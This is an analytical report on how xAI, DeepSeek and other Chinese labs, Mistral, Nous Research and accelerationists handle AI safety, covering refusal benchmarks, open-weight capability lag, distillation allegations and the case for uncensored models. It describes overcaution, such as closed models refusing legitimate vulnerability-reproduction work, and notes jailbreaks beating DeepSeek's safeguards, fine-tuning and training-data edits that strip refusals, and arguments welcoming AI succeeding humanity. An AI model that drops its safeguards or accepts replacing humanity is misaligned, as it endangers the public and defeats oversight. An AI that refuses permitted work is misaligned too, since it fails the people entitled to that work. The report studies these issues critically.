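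Grok 4.7 followed on September 21. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that the company announced record scores on LatchBio's test and on HackerBench, xAI's own test of whether a model blocks harmful hacking requests. On an earlier version of HackerBench, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or potentially harmful requests, while rivals complied with between 22.8% and 35.7%. The record on LatchBio's biology test is more informative, because a company that writes its own test chooses what counts as harmful, and its model will tend to fit that definition better than competitors' models.

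These improvements concern catastrophic risk as well as visible harms, because biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure could kill many people. They do almost nothing about loss of control. Grok 4.6's perfect score for refusing child abuse requests is also no evidence about the image tool behind the scandal, because Grok 4.6 does not produce pictures and xAI did not initially offer it on X.

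### Neglect or opposition

A former employee quoted in The Decoder said Musk deliberately made Grok less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship. If so, xAI looks like an opposed actor. Musk's public remarks about sexual content fit that description. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's Spicy mode as a risk* quotes him as saying in March 2026, after the scandal, that Grok's image generator allowed anything allowed in an R-rated film.

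Musk's remarks suggest that he takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. He has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At the launch of Grok 4, he described smarter-than-human AI as frightening, according to Béchard (2025), though he thought it would probably turn out well and said he would like to be alive to see it even if it didn't. In July 2026, he proposed that rival laboratories review each other's most advanced models before release, Fortune reported, which he would have little reason to do if he thought the danger was imaginary.

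xAI marketed a "spicy" mode for sexual content, but it also trained its models to refuse help with biological weapons and did better than its competitors in LatchBio's test. A company opposed to all safeguards would have done only what the law required. The most plausible reading is that xAI objects to restrictions on speech and sexual images, but neglected catastrophic risk by giving it too little staff and attention, even though its owner takes that risk seriously in public. Looser rules on sexual content were also a way to attract users, so the company's objection to restrictions may be partly commercial.

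### What outside pressure changed

Regulation had the most traceable effect on xAI. The company wrote one framework to meet California's law and based the next on Europe's code, as it states in both documents. Legal duties can therefore make a negligent company write down its procedures, but the frameworks are not evidence that those duties made its models safer. The change from numerical limits to "acceptable" risk arguably made the company's promises harder to enforce.

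The investigations into sexual images threatened xAI's income, and SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of them (Reuters, *inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access*, 2026). *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX also set aside more than $500 million for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. That reserve is at least five times the yearly cost of the hundred safety researchers imagined above. Fines alone would deter less. New Mexico is asking for $5,000 per wilful violation, so if a court counted each image as one violation, a hundred images would cost $500,000. The state also wants the companies to surrender profits, which could cost them much more.

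The stock listing forced SpaceX to disclose these dangers, but the company went on offering the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes that its prospectus named as risks. Some investors pressed for more information about xAI. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports a complaint from the SOC Investment Group that the filing left out Musk's statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group was concerned about whether the departures had made xAI's assets less valuable.

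Business customers may have given xAI a stronger reason to improve. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that SpaceX expected most of its AI opportunity to come from selling to businesses. The company then pitched Grok 4.5, its first model after the listing, mainly for coding and office work, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). A drug company choosing a model for its laboratories would want one that can distinguish legitimate research from a weapons project, which LatchBio measures. This would explain why xAI improved on that measure, and why it now calls refusing legitimate biology as serious a risk as helping an attacker.

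The timing does not establish whether outside pressure caused the improvement. xAI was already letting outsiders test its refusals before the listing, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April. Musk was also rebuilding the company at the time, so new managers or better training methods might have produced the improvement instead.

Government buyers seem to have applied little pressure at first. The US Department of Defense awarded xAI a contract in July 2025, the month of the Hitler posts. The contract may have contained safety conditions, but xAI evidently did not lose the work over the scandal.

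### Whether reckless companies are incompetent

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, says that cutting corners often helps a company compete, because it gets products to market sooner and more cheaply. It makes this argument in If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page that accompanies a book by two of its researchers. If MIRI is right, we can't assume that careless companies will fall behind and pose little danger.

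Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew of flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies paid huge settlements but remained among the largest in their industries. MIRI also cites the Pentagon contract that xAI won in the same month as Grok's Hitler posts.

The examples show that a reckless company can prosper, but not that recklessness usually helps. Volkswagen and Boeing were already very large when they cut corners, and reckless firms that failed early would not be famous enough to be used as examples. The two companies also operated in mature industries where the basic engineering was well understood. Building a leading AI model depends more on a small number of researchers, who can leave if they dislike how a company behaves.

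Some employees left xAI, and their complaints are partly evidence against MIRI's position. Former employees told The Verge that the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and had produced nothing fundamentally new compared with OpenAI or Anthropic. Their unhappiness about safety may have contributed to this lag by driving talented people away. The lag may also have encouraged carelessness. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies stripped out safeguards to promote a product that was behind.

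Still, xAI was always close enough to the leading developers to be dangerous. Grok 4 set benchmark records in July 2025, when the company had published no safety report for it. A year later, after losing half its founders, xAI was still close to the leaders. LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model* places the model roughly level with the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on biological tasks. It came second only to Anthropic's Opus 5 in Artificial Analysis's test of professional work, although it completed 26% of a difficult set of command-line tasks, compared with 43.5% for Opus 5. xAI's refusals had also improved by then, so Grok 4.6 is a less clear example of competence combined with recklessness than Grok 4 was.

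## DeepSeek and its Chinese peers: lack of means, neglect or policy?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that trains large language models. Liang Wenfeng, who also runs a hedge fund, founded it in 2023. The AI Safety Index gave it an F in July 2026, the same grade as xAI, but DeepSeek has fewer chips, answers to a different government and publishes its models' parameters for anyone to download.

DeepSeek may lack the means to be careful, it may have the means and not use them, or it may do only what the Chinese government requires. Outsiders should offer help in the first case, apply pressure in the second, and talk to Chinese regulators in the third. Misjudging the cause could do damage. If DeepSeek is short of computing power, for instance, American limits on chip sales would leave it even less for safety tests.

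### Chips, money and expertise

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its December 2024 model, describes a training run on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Zou, cited earlier, estimated that a competitive model would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek's figure covers a single run and the cost of competing has risen since. But Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* also describes laboratories that release open-weight models as having "far smaller budgets" than their closed rivals.

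Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

A chip shortage explains slow progress better than it explains weak safety work. Writing a safety framework takes hardly any computing power, and some safety tests cost little to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack against a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run costs $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, against roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek could therefore repeat the test a thousand times for about $1,200. It may lack people who can design such tests, since AISI needed experts to build its networks.

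### What DeepSeek knew

DeepSeek has published some safety work, including a safety assessment that came with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that attackers could trick R1 into giving dangerous answers, that better reasoning made those answers more practical, and that fine-tuning could strip the protections from a public model. They rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably better with an added conversation-screening system, which downloaded copies lack.

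Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro's safeguards failed almost every time in tests that May, partly through a weakness already known from its predecessor. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made plainly, so it had some training in refusal. But DeepSeek had apparently not fixed the weakness, even though it was already public. Fixing it takes attention more than chips, which makes this the best single piece of evidence for neglect.

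### What Beijing asks for

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer most chatbots to the Chinese public. Much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content. A national governance framework from September 2025 also discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not legally binding.

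In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, were among 17 companies that signed a Chinese industry alliance's safety commitments, which include testing models for dangers. Z.ai had already pledged, alongside Western companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish a safety framework. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Its reviewers wrote that all three companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. They wrote that leaving the safety of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity".

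That criticism is a little harsh, because a company that obeys a demanding regulator may be safer than one that writes a good framework and ignores it. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework because California required one. However, a regulator that mainly supervises public chatbots inside China has little control over a model file once someone in another country has downloaded it.

Being subject to Chinese regulation does not make DeepSeek a state programme. American officials accuse leading Chinese AI companies of military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. Chinese police and people linked to the military use these companies' chatbots. But a company can sell to a government without taking orders from it, as American AI companies do with the Pentagon.

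On this evidence, DeepSeek is mainly negligent about catastrophic risk, and the rules allow it to be. The Chinese government therefore has more influence over the company's conduct than any other outside party. If it required developers to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing their parameters, DeepSeek's domestic rivals would also be bound, so complying would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

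### How Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot differ

Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies and can't credibly claim to lack money for safety work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said its models did better on safety tests than they had expected, and that it disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. It divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. The reviewers found Z.ai more open than other Chinese companies, with some safety research built into its products and some preparation for incidents. They listed no progress for DeepSeek. Since all three companies work under the same national rules, regulation can't fully explain why DeepSeek did less.

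Z.ai's openness did not produce a cautious model, however. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Some of this work can be legitimate, so a perfect model would not refuse all of it. But refusing none of it suggests that Z.ai either set no limits in these fields or set limits that none of SaferAI's tasks reached.

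The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in the Index before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Moonshot was not among them. By December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the most capable open-weight model in the world, so the leading developer in this group had no grade.

### How far behind the leaders they are

Capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching an ability and a follower's model matching it. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders. If a leading closed model can break into a hospital's network, the hospital can use the lag to fix its security flaws before a comparable open-weight model appears. After that, anyone can use the ability without the closed model's safeguards.

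The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) used the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task rises with its ability minus the task's difficulty and is 50% when the two are equal. V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

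OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on the resulting scale, and V4 Pro scored 800. Every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model for tests they know customers will look at. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in American companies looking good, but it chose its tests before seeing any results.

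Other measurements give shorter lags. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed on par with closed models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks, and with one almost seven months older on longer simulated attacks. The research group Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*, including one from October that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index of ability and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3.

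| Source | Date in 2026 | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Z.ai GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Z.ai GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

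These estimates can all be right, because they concern different models and abilities. They also measure the gap between different dates. Raschka counts the days since the first public closed model reached the open model's score. The count was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on November 4, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23. Counting to that date would give 52 days.

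Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between what the leaders have and what anyone can download is probably longer than three months. The hacking figures are more useful than the general ones for judging catastrophic risk, and they suggest a lag of around half a year. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap may have narrowed, though Epoch AI's October estimate gives little sign that it is still narrowing.

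A model can lag by six months and still be dangerous. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its lag estimates can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

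### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can ban a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the model's parameters. Anyone can then copy them, share them and run the model on a machine the developer cannot monitor.

The number of downloads makes recall even less realistic. Alibaba said that people had downloaded its open-weight models more than 3 billion times in six months and made over 300,000 modified versions, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. The download figure is not a count of users, since one automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times. But even if only one download in a thousand produced a lasting copy, there would be 3 million copies.

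OpenClaw had a milder form of this problem. Steinberger had to rely on owners to install his security fixes, but most owners wanted to be secure. Someone who keeps an open-weight model to misuse it has no reason to accept a safer version, and criminals already build on such models. A developer therefore has to get an open-weight model's safeguards right before release and choose ones that survive fine-tuning, which refusal training often does not.

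Openness has benefits, which AISI also describes. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and no supplier can later change or withdraw it. Some safety research requires access to the parameters. These benefits are a good argument for publishing most models. The argument is weaker for a model that could help with a biological weapon, because the hospital could use a less capable model and a mistaken release could not be undone.

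### Anthropic's allegations

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a standard technique and can shorten the lag. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models based on Qwen and Meta's Llama, and its licence lets others distil R1 too (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

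Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. Anthropic says they used networks of fake accounts because it does not offer Claude in China. It counts their use in exchanges, each made up of a request and Claude's reply.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
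| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

DeepSeek's daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's, though its total was much smaller. Anthropic may have picked an unusually busy fortnight, so the true average could be lower. The figures for Alibaba have also changed. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The two periods overlap, so either the traffic surged over the summer or Anthropic later traced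 more accounts to Alibaba.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. If so, a test of either company's online service might measure Claude's ability instead of the company's own. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on chips it controlled, so forwarding could not have affected its eight-month estimate.

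If the allegations are true, they weaken the case that DeepSeek lacks means. A company that can build a system to collect close to a million exchanges a day could also assign a few engineers to fix a known weakness in its safeguards. DeepSeek might still be short of chips, which would be one reason to copy abilities it could not develop itself.

### The accuser's interests and the replies

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects it with the company's stock listing and how well Anthropic can defend its lead. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models. In his account, the harm is that competitors who distil without permission save development time and can charge less. Anthropic's own record on using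 other people's work is also mixed, since it paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by writers who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, February 2026).

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September allegations, and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's request, which arrived outside working hours, 林 reports. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it covered the June letter. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and says the whole industry uses distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but called the practice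 widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, gave a more specific answer in July, when a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Xian wrote that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports that several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

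Xian's reply is effective against the claim about Fable, although Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5 was available by about June 9, which would allow five weeks. The reply does not address the September allegations, which mostly concern Anthropic's older Opus models. Outsiders can't judge these as easily because the main evidence is in Anthropic's server records. Anthropic is specific enough about dates and numbers of accounts that the companies could contest the allegations in detail, but the responses above don't. It is therefore more likely than not that large-scale copying took place, but Anthropic is the only source for the exact totals.

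### Whether safeguards survive distillation

Anthropic's main safety argument is that distillation copies a model's abilities, but its safeguards "do not transfer". Anthropic says its own research found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges it is trained on contain little about those subjects. The proposed explanation is that the student gets better at reasoning in general and applies that to what it learned from other training data. Similarly, a person who learns to plan and check long programming tasks may get better at planning an experiment.

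The claim about safeguards is easy to accept for filters and account checks. These are separate from the model, so a student can't acquire them by learning from Claude's answers. It is less clear-cut for refusals. A student could learn to refuse if the copied exchanges contained many refusals, but a company that collects programming and reasoning tasks will gather few. Qi and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that training on harmless examples can even weaken refusals that a model already has. Distillation therefore gives a developer new abilities without matching safeguards, but the developer can add its own afterwards.

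The outside tests described above are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but Z.ai might have released an equally compliant model without any distillation. V4 Pro refused plain requests but failed under attack, which suggests thin safety training by DeepSeek more than a total loss of safeguards. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on a stronger model's answers and one on ordinary data, and compare their dangerous abilities and refusals.

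According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but Fable's safeguards degraded the results and Z.ai eventually gave up. Z.ai's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they judged those safeguards weaker. This account makes Anthropic's newest product look good, but it also reveals a weakness in an older one. If the account is accurate, safeguards can limit what developers copy from a model, but the limit depends on the least protected of the leading models, because developers can switch to that one.

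## Mistral, Nous Research and the accelerationists: doubt and rejection of safety measures

Some developers take few precautions because they think precautions are pointless or harmful. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, calls warnings about extreme risks a distraction. Nous Research, an American company, trains its models to refuse as little as possible. The accelerationists, a loose movement of technologists and investors, want AI to advance as fast as it can.

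People who doubt or reject safety measures hold four separate beliefs: that the risk of catastrophe isn't real or isn't near, that safeguards amount to censorship or concentrate power in a few companies, that faster progress is the safest course, and that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. A person can hold one and reject the others, though critics often treat these people as one camp. For example, someone who objects to censorship may be very frightened of what a handful of companies could do with AI.

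### Doubt about catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute collected Mensch's statements on the subject. In 2024 he called the debate about existential risk "ill defined" and said there was little scientific evidence for the claims made in it, including the claim that language models could help make biological weapons. He dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, as a quasi-religious idea: "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI." In February 2026 he said the bigger near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote.

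His doubt about weapons was reasonable in 2024. That January, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. But models have become much better since then, and in 2025 Grok 4 scored well above human experts in biology. A test score doesn't prove that a novice could make and spread a pathogen, but the claim that there is little evidence is no longer accurate.

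Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, makes a more careful version of the argument in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), a late September interview for the newspaper Libération. Jordan studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon and regards "superintelligence" as a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind people discussing it, but thinks it harms technology and young people when it dominates public debate. He also describes many of the worried employees at AI companies as naive 25-year-olds who have never built a product. That may be true of some, but it doesn't describe Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and was one of the Index's reviewers, and an employee's age isn't evidence of whether the danger is real.

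### Refusals and concentrated power

Eric Hartford, a software engineer who modifies open-weight models, made the best-known case against models refusing requests in his 2023 essay "Uncensored Models". He wrote, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compared a model to a knife, which its owner can use to cut anything, and saw no reason for a program on his own machine to argue with him. He added that novelists need villains who do terrible things, and that a model trained on ChatGPT's outputs inherits the values of one American company.

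Hartford conceded that refusals are good for general purposes because they stop a model from teaching people to make bombs. He wanted what he called composable alignment, in which each group starts with a model that refuses nothing and adds the restrictions it prefers. To make such a model, he deleted the examples of refusals and moralising from a training set and trained a model on the rest.

The argument is persuasive when people use a model to write novels, but much weaker when they could use it to make weapons. Shops sell knives freely because one knife can hurt only a few people, while governments control dangerous pathogens even when the owner has a legitimate use for them. Composable alignment also depends on somebody adding the restrictions. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has reasons to add them, but a person who downloads the model to cause harm will leave them out.

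Mensch worries about who controls the technology. At a summit in India in February 2026, he warned that a few large companies could gain excessive geopolitical power through AI (Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026). Fortune (2024) reports his earlier view that it wasn't safe to let American competitors set the ground rules. Later events partly support his concern. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. A European business that relied on Fable would have lost access to it because of a decision it had no say in.

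That is a good reason to want a European supplier, or a model that nobody can switch off, but it does not justify weakening the model's safeguards. An open-weight model can refuse to help with biological weapons and still keep running when an American official objects.

### Speed as the safest course

Marc Andreessen is an American venture capitalist whose firm led a large investment in Mistral in December 2023. Two months earlier, he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He described deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, as a form of murder. He also listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. On the most sympathetic reading, he is arguing that people die every day of diseases that better technology could cure, and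 that caution seems harmless only because nobody can identify the people who die as a result of it.

A rough calculation shows how much this argument depends on doubting catastrophe. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, since 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million. If AI prevented fewer deaths, an even smaller reduction would be enough. Andreessen can reply that the risk is far smaller than that, or that a delay wouldn't reduce it because less careful countries would keep developing AI. Evidence could in principle settle both claims.

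Speed can also help defenders, who can use a capable model to find flaws in their own software, but only if they get the model before attackers do. This is a stronger reason to give defenders early access than to move faster in general.

### Replacement by AI

The founding texts of effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeared in 2022. In "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", two writers using the names Beff Jezos and Bayeslord argued from physics that life tends towards forms that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process. They wrote that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Forbes later identified Jezos as the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

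Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, defends a similar conclusion more rigorously. In his 2023 talk "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not fear it. He set out his reasoning in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No single authority speaks for humanity or can decide for everyone how the world should be run.
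2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

Even if all four are correct, they show only that succession will happen, not that anyone should welcome it. Sutton argues for welcoming it by comparing AI to children, whom parents raise with good values and then let live their own lives. The comparison assumes that the successors would have something like good values, but an AI that wiped out humanity in pursuit of a worthless goal would also be a successor. Researchers who worry about loss of control doubt that AIs would have such values.

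Verdon founded Extropic, which designs energy-saving chips for AI, and Sutton does basic research. Neither is known for running a leading AI model. Their view would be far more dangerous if the head of a leading laboratory held it, because that person would have less reason to prevent a loss of control. It is also the hardest of the four views to change with evidence, because a demonstration that AI might replace people would not trouble someone who approves of that outcome.

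### Nous Research and the Hermes models

Nous Research mainly modifies models that other companies have built. It based its Hermes 3 models, released in August 2024, on three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. A year later, it based the two larger versions of Hermes 4 on Llama 3.1 and the smallest on Alibaba's Qwen3. The Hermes 3 technical report says Nous trained the model to follow instructions exactly and neutrally, whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds.

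Nous wrote a test for Hermes 4 called RefusalBench, in which a model gains points for answering requests that models commonly refuse. The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1% when it reasoned before replying, compared with about 17% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Nous reversed the scoring for three subjects: harm to children, human trafficking and exploitation, and suicide and self-harm. The company therefore accepts that a model should sometimes refuse, but it did not reverse the scoring for weapons.

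Hermes 4 probably added little to the risk of catastrophe. Its largest version used a base model that had been public for a year, and anyone with enough chips could have altered that model in the same way. The method matters more than Hermes 4 itself because it also works on stronger base models. Nous could also have done more, since the $50 million it raised in 2025 was enough to pay for tests of what its models could do in biology or hacking.

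### Mistral and Large 4

Mistral began with a position close to Hartford's. In 2023, it released its first model, Mistral 7B, without any moderation, and the model gave detailed instructions for making a bomb. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) quotes Mensch as saying, "It was not a mistake." He compared the model to a programming language, which people can use to write good or bad software, and said the responsibility lay with whoever turned it into an application. He saw Mistral's own duty as providing tools for adding restrictions. Hartford soon used Mistral 7B to build versions of his Dolphin model, which he advertised as uncensored.

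Mensch also told Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that open source was the right way to make AI secure and well evaluated. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model more closely than a closed one, but to evaluate it well they also need to know how the developer made it. Mistral published the parameters of Large 3, but the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no scientific paper, training code or description of the training data for the model.

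By October 2026, Mistral was behaving more cautiously. It opened a public preview of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on October 6 but held back the parameters for about three weeks. During that time, it had security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities attack a less restricted version of the model in realistic settings. The planned release date was October 27, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The parameters came out on October 29, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

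This was a real precaution, but Mistral kept training Large 4 during those three weeks, and the model's score on a difficult test of command-line work rose from 28% to 41%. Testers who had examined only the preview would have judged a noticeably weaker model than the one the public received.

Mistral also published figures on refusals. On hacking requests taken from three collections of harmful prompts, Mistral measured these rates:

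| Model | Harmful hacking requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 94% |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Google Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

These are good results for a company whose first model had no moderation. However, Mistral ran the comparison itself, and developers can train a model to recognise well-known prompts. The figures cover hacking but not biology, and they describe the model as Mistral released it, before anyone had fine-tuned the refusals away.

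Mistral's case against excessive refusals is strongest in computer security. Defenders often have to make an attack work to prove that a flaw is real before they fix it. On a test of reproducing a known flaw and then fixing it, the Large 4 preview scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. A hospital under attack can't wait for an American company to decide whether its request is legitimate. But reproducing a flaw is also the attacker's first step. Vetting customers, as Mistral did during the preview, would let the hospital use the model this way without giving everyone the same ability.

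Mistral could reply that attackers already had comparable tools. On a broader index of security skills, Large 4 scored 51%, behind two Chinese open-weight models with 56% and 57%, which limits the harm its release could add. But every developer just behind the leaders can make the same argument, and it gets weaker as Mistral catches up, which Mensch expects to happen with the next model.

### European law and the missing framework

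Mistral did sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists it as a signatory of the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of these.

Large 4 probably exceeds that threshold. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips, for roughly two months by Franzen's account, or about 5.2 million seconds. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ calculations a second, less than half this type's peak rate, the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

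Like Z.ai, Mistral had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found neither a framework nor any public information about whether Mistral would report serious incidents to governments. Mistral may have given European regulators documents that outsiders can't see, since the code has companies report to the EU's AI Office. In that case, its F partly reflects secrecy. The grade also doesn't account for the staged release of Large 4, which came later.

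Mistral can use 3,800 advanced chips for two months, so a lack of resources is a poor excuse. It doesn't oppose every safeguard, and has made commitments against child sexual abuse material. It tends to act on harms that its leaders recognise, that customers care about or that the law covers, and to do little visible about those Mensch considers imaginary.

### Opposing rules and opposing precautions

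A developer's position on safety laws doesn't reliably show how careful it is, since an opponent may still run a careful laboratory and a company that accepts a law may do no more than it requires. Mensch has been on both sides of regulation. In July 2025 he joined other European executives in asking the EU to pause its AI Act for two years, and Mistral signed the act's code of practice the same month. He has called the act far from ideal but workable.

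The Future of Life Institute's evidence on other companies shows that views and conduct are only loosely connected. SB 1047 was a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

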